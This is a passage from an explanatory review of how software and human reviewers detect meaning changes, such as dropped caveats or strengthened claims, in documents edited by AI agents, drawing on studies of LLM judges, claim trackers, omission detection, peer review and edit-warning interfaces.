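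Models can favour a text because of its position, so the software runs each comparison twice, reversing the order of the texts the second time. If both answers favour the same text but differ in strength, it keeps the weaker answer. If they favour different texts, it counts the pair as a tie. Depending on the task and the rewriting model, 7% to 18% of pairs of scientific findings got conflicting answers. A stronger model reviewed these conflicts, classified half of them as ties and couldn't resolve another third.

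The researchers tested an early version of the judge, which could answer only A, B or tie. They used scientific findings that other models had edited to be more certain, less certain or neither, usually by changing a few words. The judge got the direction right in 99 of 100 pairs where the edit lowered certainty and 91 of 100 where it raised it. In 100 pairs where certainty was meant to stay the same, it wrongly chose A or B in 13 and gave inconsistent answers in another 25.

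Those 13 errors, which remain even when inconsistent answers are counted as ties, matter because most claims in a document don't change. If 20 of 200 aligned claims changed in certainty, the judge would catch 18 to 20 of them at these rates but also raise about 23 false alarms. It would probably miss more of the changes that agents actually make, because the planted edits were often blatant, such as adding "definitely".

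Participants in the human study disagreed so much about real rewrites that the researchers used the group's average as the standard. They measured how well each participant's ratings matched the average of the others. On Kendall's rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, a typical participant scored 0.34 and the judge 0.47. Excluding ties, the judge agreed with the group on roughly 74% of pairs of items, and a typical participant on 67%.

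That is good enough for choosing which edits to read first, but not for approving edits automatically. The participants had also passed a screening test that required them to give the majority's answer on at least four of five examples, so ordinary readers could agree even less often.

Belem and colleagues validated the judge only on texts that express the same claim, so it depends on claims being matched correctly. It also misses most changes that don't affect certainty. One rewrite replaced the numbers of patients who had stopped two treatments because of bleeding with "significantly more patients". The judge rated the rewrite only marginally less certain, but a reviewer would want to know that the numbers had been removed.

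### Tracking what happens to each claim

Liao and colleagues measured retractions with a claim tracker that uses a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model first lists the claims in the original paragraph, with an instruction to keep their original strength. It does this once per paragraph, so the tracker checks every rewrite against the same list. The model then reads the original, the list and a rewrite, and labels each claim as kept, strengthened, weakened, scoped (limited to the tested settings), retracted or dropped. It also quotes the shortest passage of the rewrite that expresses the claim or its change, which would let a reviewer go straight to the new wording.

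For the drug sentence, the tracker would probably label the claim about relapse as strengthened. It might miss the caveat about the length of follow-up, because its prompt excludes "pure descriptions of procedure or setup" and the caveat could count as one. Anyone adapting the tracker for medical reports or policies would need to change that part of the prompt.

The tracker also has no label for a claim that appears only in the rewrite, because it starts from the old claims. If several labels fit a claim, it reports only the highest-ranked one in a fixed order. Scoping ranks above strengthening, so a claim that became both narrower and more certain would appear only as scoped.

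To find added doubts, the researchers used a separate program that labels each sentence of the rewrite and checks it against the original. They tested it by planting 441 sentences of known types in the authors' paragraphs. The program flagged 97% of the unsupported qualifications and 6% of the other sentences, which stated new claims or repeated limitations already in the paragraph.

Some planted sentences denied a claim that the authors had made, and others denied a stronger claim that they had never made. The program told the two apart correctly only 31% of the time, while guessing would have been right about half the time. The distinction matters because an author would want to stop the first kind of denial but might welcome the second.

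The planted sentences did not test the claim tracker, so the researchers had three models relabel 762 claims from 120 rewrites and compared the new labels with the original labels.

| Model that relabelled the claims | Same label | Kappa, all six labels | Kappa, retracted or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash again | 87% | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81% | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73% | 0.49 | 0.35 |

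Even the same model, with random word choice turned off, changed 13% of the labels on a second run. Most of the disagreements were about whether the rewrite had weakened a claim or retracted it. The two PhD students who read the full papers often disagreed with the tracker about this too, but their answers imply that they both saw some change in at least 36 of the 46 claims it had marked as retracted. The tracker is therefore more reliable at finding changed claims than at describing how they changed.

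Going further and asking a model which version is right would be a mistake. Liao and colleagues had a model judge whether a summary of the paper's evidence supported each original claim. Two other students checked a sample of its answers. Both agreed with the model on nine of the 12 claims it had called supported, but on none of the 12 it had called overstated or contradicted.

### Parsers for structured documents

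Comparing every claim takes many calls to a model. A shortcut is to have one model read both documents and give a single similarity score. Laban and colleagues tested this shortcut while building DELEGATE-52, their benchmark of repeated editing. For each of the benchmark's 52 kinds of document, they had written a parser, a program that sorts the text into labelled fields. The recipe parser, for example, extracts the name, quantity and unit of each ingredient, then the steps and the tips. In the similarity score computed from these fields, ingredients and steps each count for 40%, and tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers this score sharply, while writing 200 g as 0.2 kg or reordering the ingredients has no effect.

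The researchers compared the parsers' scores with those of general methods on 9,851 edited documents. GPT-5.4, which rated each pair from 0 to 100, came closest to the parsers, with a rank correlation of 0.634. Squaring that figure gives the share of the variation in the parsers' scores that its ratings account for, about 40%. However, any method can mark down a document that has lost half its text. For documents within 20% of their original length, the correlation fell to 0.474, or about 22% of the variation. The paper's statement that general methods capture "at most 25% of the variance" is therefore true only of these harder cases. These are the cases that matter to a reviewer, since anyone would notice that half a report was missing.

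GPT-5.4 tended to rate damaged documents too highly when they still looked like the originals. Methods that count matching characters or words tended to penalise harmless rewording.

The parsers are also an imperfect standard, because a different weight for tips would change the recipe scores. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the researchers' choices. GPT-5.4 had to reduce each document to one number, which is harder than checking one claim at a time. The experiment is a good argument against using a single score, but it doesn't show that a model can't compare individual claims.

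Ordinary prose has no standard fields, so no parser can capture everything in a report, but parts of many reports and policies are regular enough to parse. "Clinics shall report side effects within a day" has an actor (clinics), an action (report side effects), a deadline (a day) and a strength ("shall"). A parser that stores these separately would show a change from "shall" to "should" as a change in strength, however much the agent reworded the rest. A similar method could handle doses, dates, definitions and tables.

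### Finding claims that have disappeared

Models are worse at spotting missing text than added text. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, and asked for the missing lines. The documents were poems, lists of numbers and changes to program code. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F-score of 71.2 out of 100, with 87.3 on poems but only 30.9 on code. Three models scored about 99.5 at finding lines inserted into poems, but between 30 and 74 at finding missing lines.

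Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a problem for reviewing edits, where the agent may have dropped only one caveat.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model looks up relevant words in its input, because a deleted line leaves nothing to look up. Their evidence is that scores rose by an average of 35.7% when they put a marker wherever they had removed a line.

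An ordinary diff program would find almost all lines deleted word for word, so a reviewer doesn't need a model to find them. A program could also use the diff to insert the marker "[text removed here]" at each deletion before passing the new version to an LLM judge. This should work when the agent has replaced only a few passages. After a full rewrite, the diff would mark deletions nearly everywhere, so the software would have to look for missing claims instead of missing lines.

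The 14 models are now old, and newer ones probably do much better on this test. *The Text Uncanny Valley* (2026), which reuses it, notes that the test requires exact text matching. So even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model notices a missing idea after the surrounding sentences have changed.

Research on medical notes is better evidence of what models could do in 2026. AI scribes write a doctor's note from a conversation with a patient, and *One note in three* (2026) reports how well LLM judges caught errors in these notes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling notes with added or altered content from clean ones. For notes with a missing fact, they scored only 0.50 to 0.63. Rewording the judges' instructions did not fix this at the amount of reasoning such judges normally use.

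Listing the important facts first and then checking the note for each one helped, because models are better at judging whether a particular fact is present than whether anything is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper, reports that an automatic search for better instructions produced the same listing step, although the search wasn't set up to include it.

The method caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. If 100 of 1,000 notes lacked an important fact, it would flag about 25 of those 100, miss the other 75, and wrongly flag about 24 complete notes. The flags are useful because each identifies the missing fact, but an unflagged note could easily be incomplete.

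Checking an edit should be easier than checking a scribe's note. A scribe is supposed to leave out most of the conversation, so the judge has to decide which facts matter. An agent asked to fix grammar shouldn't remove any claims, so the software can report every claim in the old version that is missing from the new one. If the agent is asked to shorten the document, however, many claims should disappear, and the reviewer has to decide which losses are acceptable.

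The listing method also missed facts that appeared elsewhere in the note. Similarly, if the drug report's methods section still gives the length of follow-up, the software may count the caveat as present after it has disappeared from the results, where readers need it. Looking for a counterpart in the same section first would reduce this problem.

A claim can also survive only in part. *Beyond Omission* (2026) compared three models' answers in Bengali and English and scored missing content separately from content that was wrong or insufficient. Counting only missing content showed no clear difference between the languages, but two of the models did clearly worse in Bengali when wrong or insufficient content was counted too. An editing tool that labels claims only as "present" or "missing" can also overlook partial losses. For example, it could mark the follow-up caveat as present because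 "six-week" is still in the sentence.

### Matching the steps of an argument

Pairing claims one to one fails when an agent merges several sentences into one. *ProofDiff* (Tsafrir, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes software that allows for such merges when comparing two versions of a mathematical proof. It divides each proof into units, such as definitions, theorems and proof steps, and links every unit to the passage it came from. A language model then proposes matches between single units or groups of units, with a reason and a confidence score for each match.

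In one example, a model shortened a detailed proof of the mean value theorem. The software matched six units of the long version with one unit of the short version. A one-to-one method would have paired that unit with only one of the six and listed the other five as missing.

The software labels any unit without a match "unresolved". Only a person can change that to "unique", because the program may have failed to find the match. The same caution would suit a tool for reports, which could list the follow-up caveat as "no counterpart found" and let the author decide whether it's really gone.

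ProofDiff also records how the units of a proof depend on one another, for example when a step uses an earlier result or applies a definition. This could help with edits that change the meaning of distant text. If an agent changed the report's definition of relapse, the reviewer could use these records to find the results that rely on it. But ProofDiff has no relation for a caveat that limits a claim, so a version for reports would have to add one.

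The software does not yet use these dependencies to find matches; they are there for people to inspect. The model that proposes matches is given only a description of each unit, so it could match two steps that look alike but depend on different assumptions.

Tsafrir and colleagues tried the software on only four pairs of short, AI-written proofs and did not measure how many correct matches it missed. They themselves inspected the 21 matches it proposed. Proofs label many of their parts and state explicitly what follows from what. Most reports don't, so the software would have to infer more of their structure and would probably make more mistakes.

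## How often people notice changed meaning

Software misses many meaning changes, so a person has to catch the rest. The evidence in this section comes from studies of related tasks: spotting a changed word in a short passage, finding errors in a scientific paper, and approving text that AI wrote. None of these studies gave people a diff and counted how many softened claims or dropped caveats they missed.

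### One changed word in a short passage

Psychologists use a method called text-change detection. A participant reads a short passage, the screen goes blank briefly, and the passage returns, either unchanged or with one different word. The participant then says whether anything changed.

Sturt, Sanford and colleagues used the method in 2004 to test how precisely readers remember word meanings. In one passage, some participants read that everybody wondered which man got into trouble, and others read that everybody wondered what was going on that night. The next sentence reported the arrest of the man with the hat. On the second showing, "hat" became either "cap" or "dog". Linguists say that a phrase is in focus when it answers a question the text has raised, so "the man with the hat" is in focus after the first opening but not the second.

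Readers usually noticed the change to "dog" whether or not the phrase was in focus, but they missed the change to "cap" more often when the phrase was out of focus. Sturt and colleagues concluded that readers store a word's meaning only roughly when nothing draws attention to it. A reader who remembers only "some kind of headgear" has no reason to notice the change to "cap".

A later eye-tracking experiment at the University of Glasgow measured this. Thirty-two students each read 56 short passages twice, knowing that a word might change between readings, and in half of the passages one did. In the 24 passages that tested the effect of focus, the new word was always close in meaning to the old one, such as "door" for "exit" or "puppy" for "kitten".

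| | Word in focus | Word out of focus |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a change when there was one | 77.6% | 65.6% |
| Reported a change when there was none | 15.6% | 20.8% |

The second row shows that some of the correct answers must have been lucky guesses. Let h be the detection rate and g the rate of false alarms. If readers who noticed nothing guessed "change" as often as they did on unchanged passages, the share p who really noticed is

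p = (h − g) / (1 − g)

This gives detection rates of about 73% for words in focus and 57% for words out of focus. Students missed about 43% of the out-of-focus changes even though they had only three sentences to read and had been warned that a word might change.

Edits to hedges probably resemble these harder cases. Changing "suggest" to "show" substitutes a word with a similar meaning, and a hedge seldom answers the question a reader has in mind. Someone reading "the drug may have reduced relapse" mostly wants to know what the drug did. But the Glasgow experiment changed only nouns, so it can't confirm this.

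Sanford, Sanford and colleagues (2005), in *Depth of lexical-semantic processing and sentential load*, used the same method and found that participants noticed fewer changes in sentences that took more effort to read. Some of these sentences had harder grammar ("the doctor whom the nurse called" is harder than "the doctor who called the nurse"), and others made it harder to keep track of who or what they were about. A separate experiment on the second kind of difficulty showed that readers still understood the sentences. A reviewer who understands a dense paragraph may therefore still miss a word that changed in it.

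People notice even fewer changes when they don't expect any. In a 1995 experiment by Raney and Rayner, participants read passages twice, and in half of the passages a synonym replaced a word on the second reading. Nobody had asked the participants to look for changes, and they reported being unaware of any.

These experiments test memory for wording, since the old text is gone by the time the new one appears. An author who knows the old draft and reads only the agent's new version is in a similar position, except that the author's gap is hours or days and the students' was half a second. A diff shows both wordings at once, so a reviewer who uses one should spot changed words better than the students did, though we can't tell from these experiments how much better.

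### Errors that expert readers miss

Professional reviewers read longer texts and have more at stake, but they also miss a lot. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) planted nine major and five minor errors of method in each of three papers, then sent the papers to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. They found only about one in five of the minor errors, according to *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022).

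Some reviewers may have noticed more errors than they reported because, as Houghton points out, a reviewer who has found grounds to reject a paper can stop listing its faults. However, this can't explain most of the misses, because the reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors. The most frequently detected error was biased randomization, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported it, compared with under 40% of the others.

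Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned peer reviewers to a face-to-face course, a self-taught package or no training, and found that training had only a small effect on the number of errors they found. Cochrane, which pools the results of medical research, later reviewed ten studies and concluded that training peer reviewers may slightly improve error detection.

The 30% figure is hard to apply to edits because reviewing a paper is a different task. A person with a diff can see every changed word and only has to decide which changes matter, whereas a BMJ reviewer has no sound version of the paper to compare with the flawed one and has to know how a trial should work to spot an error. But the planted errors were serious faults that any reviewer would want to report, while a deleted "may" can look like good editing.

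Changing a definition is closer to the kind of meaning change that expert readers face. If an agent changes the definition of relapse in the drug report, for example, the diff doesn't mark any results that now contradict it, so the reviewer has to find them.

People are very bad at noticing changed meaning. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) gave 260 readers a published trial report and asked them to look for discrepancies in its tables and figures. A discrepancy was a pair of statements that can't both be true. For example, the report gave a figure of 18.1% for a group of 200 patients, which is impossible because each patient is 0.5% of the group. The report contained 39 discrepancies. Readers missed 95.3% of them, and 62% of readers found none.

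Half of the readers were medical students, but experience made only a modest difference. Readers who had published research and spent at least the median time on the task found only 11.5% of the discrepancies. The discrepancy readers noticed most often was a difference between the two groups of patients at the start of the trial, and 82% of readers missed it.

Many of these discrepancies were arithmetical, and a changed definition would probably be easier to spot than an impossible percentage. The readers were also volunteers whom the researchers approached at conferences and workplaces, and they were not responsible for the report. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a reviewer who approved a changed definition also checked everything that depends on it.

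### Doctors checking AI drafts

Many primary care physicians now use AI to draft replies to patients' online messages, according to Medical Economics. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewed such drafts, some of which contained errors, and could revise them before sending. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that they missed, on average, two thirds of the drafts with errors. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 participants dealt with the errors inadequately. These figures imply a sample of only about 20 physicians, so the true rate could be quite different.

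"Inadequately" is also broad, so a physician who noticed something odd and corrected only part of it might count as having missed the error. The physicians had no earlier, correct reply to compare with the draft, so the simulation is closer to reading an agent's new text alone than to reading a diff.

Human review sometimes works much better. *For the record*, a 2026 review of research on software that writes clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words often produce nonsense, which attracts attention, and a clinician who dictated a note knows what it should say. An agent's edit usually leaves a fluent sentence, so the wording doesn't alert a reviewer to a change in meaning.

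The same review suggests that missing content may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to recognise that something is absent. For example, if an edit drops the drug report's caveat that follow-up was short, nothing in the new version prompts the reader to ask about it. A diff shows the deleted clause, which is probably its biggest advantage over reading the new text alone.

### Writers who approve AI versions of their own opinions

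An author should be the best judge of whether a text still says what they think. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg et al., 2026) tested this with 1,501 UK adults. Each writer gave an opinion on three political proposals, first as a rating from 0 to 100, then as bullet points, and then as a paragraph of at least 100 words. An AI model then wrote its own paragraph from one of these three inputs. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT, all current when the study began in June 2025.

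The researchers asked the writers to edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion. The writers changed only 23% of the paragraphs, and most of those edits were tiny. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those cases they said it expressed their opinion better.

A separate group of 10,017 readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. The researchers compared readers' impressions of the same writer from each version, with the writer's edits included. They left out the 15.7% of cases in which the writer preferred their own paragraph, since few people would send a text they liked less. The table shows four of the 29 qualities readers judged and how acceptable writers said they would find a change in each.

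| Quality | Change with AI, in points out of 100 | Writers' acceptance, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clear | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| Relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| Extreme in political opinion | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Writers who used AI also seemed more confident (+7.8) and optimistic (+9.6), and less angry (−3.7). Readers took them to be better educated and richer. Writers generally disliked the idea of AI changing how their opinions, emotions or background came across, but they approved paragraphs that changed all three.

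The changes were smaller when the model had the writer's full paragraph, which is the condition most like editing. Readers' impressions moved by an average of 4.8 points across 20 rating scales when the model was asked to "rewrite" the paragraph and 6.0 when it was asked to "improve" it, compared with 10.5 when it had only the writer's rating.

Perceived confidence rose most for writers whose own paragraphs made them seem unusually unsure. They gained 18.3 points, while writers who already seemed very sure gained 2.6. An editor that deletes hedges would produce this pattern, because a confident text has few to delete. But the study can't show that this happened, because it measured readers' impressions of the writers and didn't count hedges.

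### Whether the writers noticed

The writers may have seen the changes and accepted them for the sake of clearer prose. To test this, Röttger and colleagues repeated the experiment with 669 new writers and showed some of them a warning, such as "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". Writers had to acknowledge the warning before editing and again before choosing a version. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it. They concluded that ignorance probably doesn't explain why writers prefer AI text.

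The experiment shows that a general warning doesn't change writers' behaviour, but it leaves open whether they overlooked the changes in meaning or tolerated them. The warning described what AI tends to do without identifying the sentences it had changed. A person can believe that AI exaggerates and still not notice that "I lean towards" has become "I firmly support".

In a third experiment, approval was again a poor guide to accuracy. The researchers had software choose, from several AI drafts, the one most likely to match how extreme the writer's own paragraph seemed. This roughly halved the exaggeration, from 7.4 points to 3.4, but the share of writers who preferred the AI version fell from 58.9% to 48.8%, probably because the more accurate drafts seemed less confident and less clear. A company that judged its editing agent by how often users accept its edits could therefore end up choosing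 a less faithful agent.

The differences also affected readers. In a game with real money, readers entrusted an average of about 1.6p more of a 20p stake to writers who had used AI. In another experiment, AI paragraphs shifted readers' own opinions more than human ones did. Both effects were largest for paragraphs where AI had most changed how the writer came across.

These writers were paid participants with little to lose. Röttger and colleagues note that someone who signs a medical report or a contract might read the AI version more carefully, so their study is better evidence about quick emails and posts than about documents with legal consequences.

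### Authors editing AI-written abstracts

Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, gave people more reason to be careful. They asked 297 participants with a background in computer science to edit three abstracts each for an imaginary conference, and offered a $15 bonus if at least two of three reviewers accepted a participant's edited abstract. Some abstracts came from published papers, and GPT-4o had written the others from extracts of the same papers. The researchers told half of the participants where the abstracts came from.

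The table gives the average edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other.

| Abstract | Source hidden | Source disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 310.0 | 247.9 |
| Written by AI | 245.1 | 210.5 |

When they didn't know the source, authors changed AI-written abstracts about a fifth less than human-written ones. They also found the AI text slightly easier to read, and authors who found a text readable edited it less, whatever its source. Authors with doctorates, however, edited AI text more than human text. Hazra and colleagues suggest that experience in academic writing helps people recognise the peculiarities of AI prose, and that less experienced authors mistake its fluency for quality.

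Telling authors that AI had written the abstract didn't make them edit it more. The average edit fell from 245 to 210 characters, though a difference that small could be chance. Like the warnings to opinion writers, a "written by AI" label doesn't guarantee closer attention.

But the number of edits is an indirect measure of checking, because an author who reads a good abstract carefully may change little or nothing. The researchers had not planted any errors, so they did not know which statements were wrong and could not count how many the authors missed.

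The reviewers in this experiment could compare the published abstract with the edited one, but the researchers asked them whether the edited abstract did justice to the research, not what had changed. Between 71% and 77% of abstracts passed in each group, with no clear difference by source. If some of the accepted abstracts had lost a hedge, the results wouldn't show whether the reviewers had missed the loss or thought it unimportant.

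### Three reasons for a miss

That ambiguity is present in most of this research. A reviewer may approve a harmful edit because they never looked at it, looked but didn't notice the change, or noticed it and judged it harmless. These causes need different remedies, so it helps to know how common each one is.

People often don't check a text even when they have been asked to. In the experiment by Cole and colleagues, only 30% of readers afterwards described searching both of the report's main tables for discrepancies. Many had instead been thinking about the trial's conclusions or comparing its two groups of patients. Clinicians surveyed for *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (2026) said they verified an average of 70% of what AI drafted for them. Those who trusted the software more checked less of its output, and those who had seen it make errors checked more. Skipping text isn't always careless,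 according to the paper, since an experienced user may concentrate on the passages most likely to be wrong.

The Glasgow experiment is the best evidence that people can look at a change without registering it. The students knew what to look for and had only three sentences to read. When the 19 students with enough eye-tracking data missed a change, they still slowed down at the right place, spending about 0.7 seconds on the phrase containing the changed word, compared with 0.55 seconds when nothing had changed. The sample is small, but it suggests that urging reviewers to concentrate won't prevent every miss of this kind. Marking the changed word should help more.

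Misjudging a change is the hardest cause to measure, because it depends on who decides what counts as harmful. Some significant differences in the trial report lacked the asterisk that marked others, and Cole and colleagues at first counted a miss whenever a reader didn't report a missing asterisk. They removed most of these cases after realising that readers might have noticed the missing asterisks and decided they weren't discrepancies. The same doubt arises whenever a reviewer accepts an agent's change from "suggest" to "indicate".

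The three causes combine by multiplication. A reviewer catches a harmful edit only if they look at it, register the change and object to it:

P(catch) = P(look) × P(register, if they look) × P(object, if they register)

Suppose a reviewer looks at 70% of the edits, registers 66% of the changes they look at, and objects to 80% of the harmful ones they register. The first two figures are based on the survey and the uncorrected Glasgow rate for words out of focus, and the third is invented. The reviewer would then catch 0.70 × 0.66 × 0.80, or about 37%, of the harmful changes. If a diff made the reviewer register every change they looked at, that share would rise only to 56%, because they would still skip some edits and accept some harmful changes they had registered.

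A diff could also make people look less carefully. They may skim a revision with 200 coloured marks, particularly when most of the marks are commas and synonyms and one button accepts them all. A diff also doesn't show which changes matter, since the deletion of "may have" looks the same as the deletion of a redundant phrase. Detection rates should still be higher with a diff than for readers who had to rely on memory, but the improvement could be anywhere from large to negligible. Any estimate of its size will be a guess until someone measures how many lost hedges and caveats people catch in a diff.

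## Marking and warning about edits inside the document

An editing program handles the old and new wording of each edit before the reviewer sees either, so besides displaying a diff, it could label some edits, warn about others, or ask the reviewer to explain a decision. Researchers have tested several such designs. Some helped people reject bad edits, while others mainly made them faster or more confident.

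### An editor that flags new information

Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the Chat*, presented InkSync, an early editor built around such labels. Its language model, GPT-4, can't change the document directly. It proposes each edit as a record with named fields, and the editor makes the change only if the author accepts it. For part of the drug sentence, the record might look like this:

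```
{
  "original_text": "the drug may have reduced relapse",
  "replace_text": "the drug reduced relapse",
  "component": "chat",
  "new_info": "0"
}
```

The original text must match the document exactly, as in the replacement tools described earlier. The "component" field records which feature of the editor produced the suggestion. The "new_info" field is 1 if the model classifies the edit as adding information to the document, and 0 otherwise.

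The editor underlines the passage and shows a word diff, with buttons to accept or dismiss the edit. The model is instructed to make small edits that make sense on their own, so the author sees "on noon" become "at noon" instead of "on" become "at".

Edits that add information go through up to three more steps:

1. **Warn.** The menu next to the edit says that it contains new, unverified information.
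2. **Verify.** If the author clicks a button, the model suggests search queries, which open in an ordinary search engine. The author reads the results and decides whether the information is right.
3. **Audit.** Later, the author or someone else opens a view of the finished document that highlights all text from the AI, in yellow if it added information and in grey if it didn't. The auditor marks each passage as verified, incorrect or not sure.

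The design assumes that a model can judge whether a statement was already in the document, even if it may be unable to judge whether the statement is true. The researchers labelled 200 edits by hand without seeing the flags, and their labels matched the model's 97.5% of the time.

### How much the warnings helped

To test the warnings, Laban and colleagues asked 35 people to tailor emails from an imaginary travel agency to particular customers. The participants could ask the model for suggestions, and the researchers had it introduce subtle factual errors in every other reply. Each participant edited one email without the warning and verification steps and another with them.

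| Average per session | Without warnings | With warnings and verification |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong edits suggested | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Wrong edits accepted | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Share of wrong edits kept out | 23.4% | 43.5% |

The paper's introduction gives the reduction in accepted errors as 44%, but the table shows a fall from 2.3 to 1.7, which is a reduction of 26%. The 44% seems to be the share of wrong edits that people kept out when they had the warnings. The gain is still worth having, since the warnings helped people keep out roughly one more wrong edit in every five.

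The introduction also says that auditing identified up to 73% of wrong edits, but in the results, 73% is the combined share that people either dismissed while editing with warnings or marked as incorrect in the audit. If the warnings kept out 43.5% of wrong edits, the audit caught about another 30%, or roughly half of the remaining 56%.

Some of the improvement may have come from practice. The paper lists the email without warnings as the first task and doesn't mention varying the order, so participants may have grown more suspicious by the second task. About half of the suggestions were wrong, far more than a normal user would see, which gave participants more reason to check. They still accepted more than half of the wrong edits when they had a warning system.

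Each verification took 44 seconds on average, and participants started about two per email, although the model suggested about six edits. The study can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the suggested searches, because participants always had both or neither.

### Warnings about what an edit removes

InkSync would probably give no warning about the drug edit. It prompts the model to answer 0 when an edit rephrases a fact already in the document, and deleting "may have" looks like a rephrasing. Deleting the caveat about follow-up adds no information either. The audit view also misses deletions, because it highlights text that came from the AI and a deleted sentence leaves nothing to highlight.

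The study therefore supports warning people about added facts, but it is only weak evidence for warning them about lost hedges and caveats. A reviewer who gets used to the warnings might assume that an edit without one is safe.

The record format would be easy to extend with two fields, one recording whether the edit removes information and the other whether it raises or lowers certainty. The warning could then quote the affected words, for example "This edit removes 'may have'". The author should often be able to check such a warning more quickly than a new fact, since comparing the two wordings doesn't require a web search.

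How accurately a model would fill in those fields is an open question. Models are worse at noticing missing text than added text, but the record should help because the old and new wording are short and sit next to each other. The simple rules suggested earlier for spotting deleted hedges and negations could also set some of the flags.

There is some evidence that naming a difference helps people see it. *What's the Difference?* (2025) asked 50 people to describe how two groups of short AI-written texts differed. Without help, fewer than 60% noticed a difference in gender, and only 25% noticed a difference in the crops mentioned. More people succeeded, especially with the crops, when they saw the pattern of words that set the groups apart. Participants had to pick out one systematic difference from a lot of random variation, which is a different task from reading a diff, although a reviewer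 with 200 coloured marks has a similar problem.

### Marking matching phrases

A program can also mark the phrases that differ in meaning, as the software described earlier does, and leave the reviewer to judge them. Briakou, Goyal and Carpuat (2023), in *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting*, tested whether such marks help people. They worked with translations, where the reader can't use a word diff.

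The program marks phrases in pairs, one in each text, to show the reader what changed into what. It uses a model to score how closely two sentences match in meaning, then deletes one pair of aligned phrases at a time and checks how much the score rises. A large rise means that the deleted pair probably contains the difference. A pair can also include a phrase with no counterpart in the other text, so the method could in principle mark a dropped caveat.

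Deleting long phrases would often raise the score most, but marking half a sentence doesn't help a reader much. The program therefore chooses the pair p with the highest value of

R(S without p) × b(p)

where S is the pair of sentences, R is the score for how well they match, and b(p) favours short phrases. When R is zero or positive, b(p) = e^(−|p|/|S|), in which |p| and |S| are the lengths of the phrases and of the two sentences together. (When R is negative, the minus sign in the exponent disappears, so that longer phrases still lose out.)

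Suppose the two sentences have 20 words in total. Deleting four words gives a score of 2.0, and deleting ten gives 2.2. The values are 2.0 × e^(−0.2) = 1.64 and 2.2 × e^(−0.5) = 1.33, so the program marks the four words. It then removes them and repeats the search until the remaining text matches or no deletion improves the score enough.

In the first experiment, bilingual participants looked for small differences in meaning between English sentences and their French or Spanish translations. Each language pair had 12 participants, and a randomly chosen half saw the highlights. One planted change replaced "the title of executive producer" with "a senior role", the kind of vaguer wording an editing agent might introduce. Participants with highlights found more of the differences and raised fewer false alarms. They also agreed with each other more, with Cohen's kappa rising from 0.51 to 0.66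 for French and from 0.33 to 0.52 for Spanish.

The second experiment tested whether highlights helped people detect serious errors in 50 English translations of Portuguese texts. Ten translations contained errors such as invented or untranslated text. In another ten, the researchers had changed one or two words to reverse the meaning, for example "benefits" to "harms". The highlights clearly raised the detection rate for these reversals, which people without highlights often overlooked completely. They made no clear difference for the other errors, which people mostly noticed anyway but sometimes rated as minor.

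This is the most encouraging result for marking meaning changes, because a reversed word in a fluent sentence is easy to miss. But the evidence is weaker than it looks. The first experiment used a lenient significance threshold, accepting a one-in-ten risk of a chance result, and its statistical test treated each person's 25 answers as if they came from separate people. The second reports 40 participants, but the number of judgements it describes would need only 20.

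The test probably also produced fewer false highlights than a real document would, because the researchers drew most of the harmless translations from those that the underlying model already treated as equivalent. Even so, some participants complained about "a high percentage of false positives". Participants didn't clearly raise more false alarms about serious errors, so they seem to have dismissed most of the false highlights. One participant worried that relying on the highlights would make readers less aware of errors in unmarked text. The researchers did not measure this effect, which is the greater danger for a reviewer whose tool misses lost hedges.

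*QE4PE* (2025), a study of professional translators correcting machine translations, found a less favourable result. The effect of highlights on speed and quality depended on the subject, the language and how fast the translator worked. Highlights made by people helped little more than automatic ones, and translators couldn't tell the two apart. Greater accuracy may therefore not be enough to make highlights useful. The study suggests showing a proposed correction alongside each highlight to explain why it is there.

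### Showing the original beside the change

Most of these designs assume that people will judge an edit better when they can see the old wording. An earlier experiment with InkSync partly tests this. Laban and colleagues had 52 people edit travel emails with different versions of the program. In one version, the chat replied with text that participants had to work into the email themselves. In another, it put its edits into the email as word diffs. Participants rated how easily they could integrate suggestions at 4.3 out of 5 with the diffs, compared with 3.2 with the chat text.

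The diffs didn't reduce serious mistakes. Five of the 29 emails edited with the plain chat contained a major factual error, and so did five of the 30 edited with diffs. The numbers are small, and participants with diffs added more recommendations, which gave them more chances to add a wrong one. Most of the errors were false claims, and seeing that a claim is new doesn't help a reader judge whether it's true. A lost hedge is a fairer test of a diff, because a reader can spot it by comparing the old and new wording, but this experiment didn't include any.

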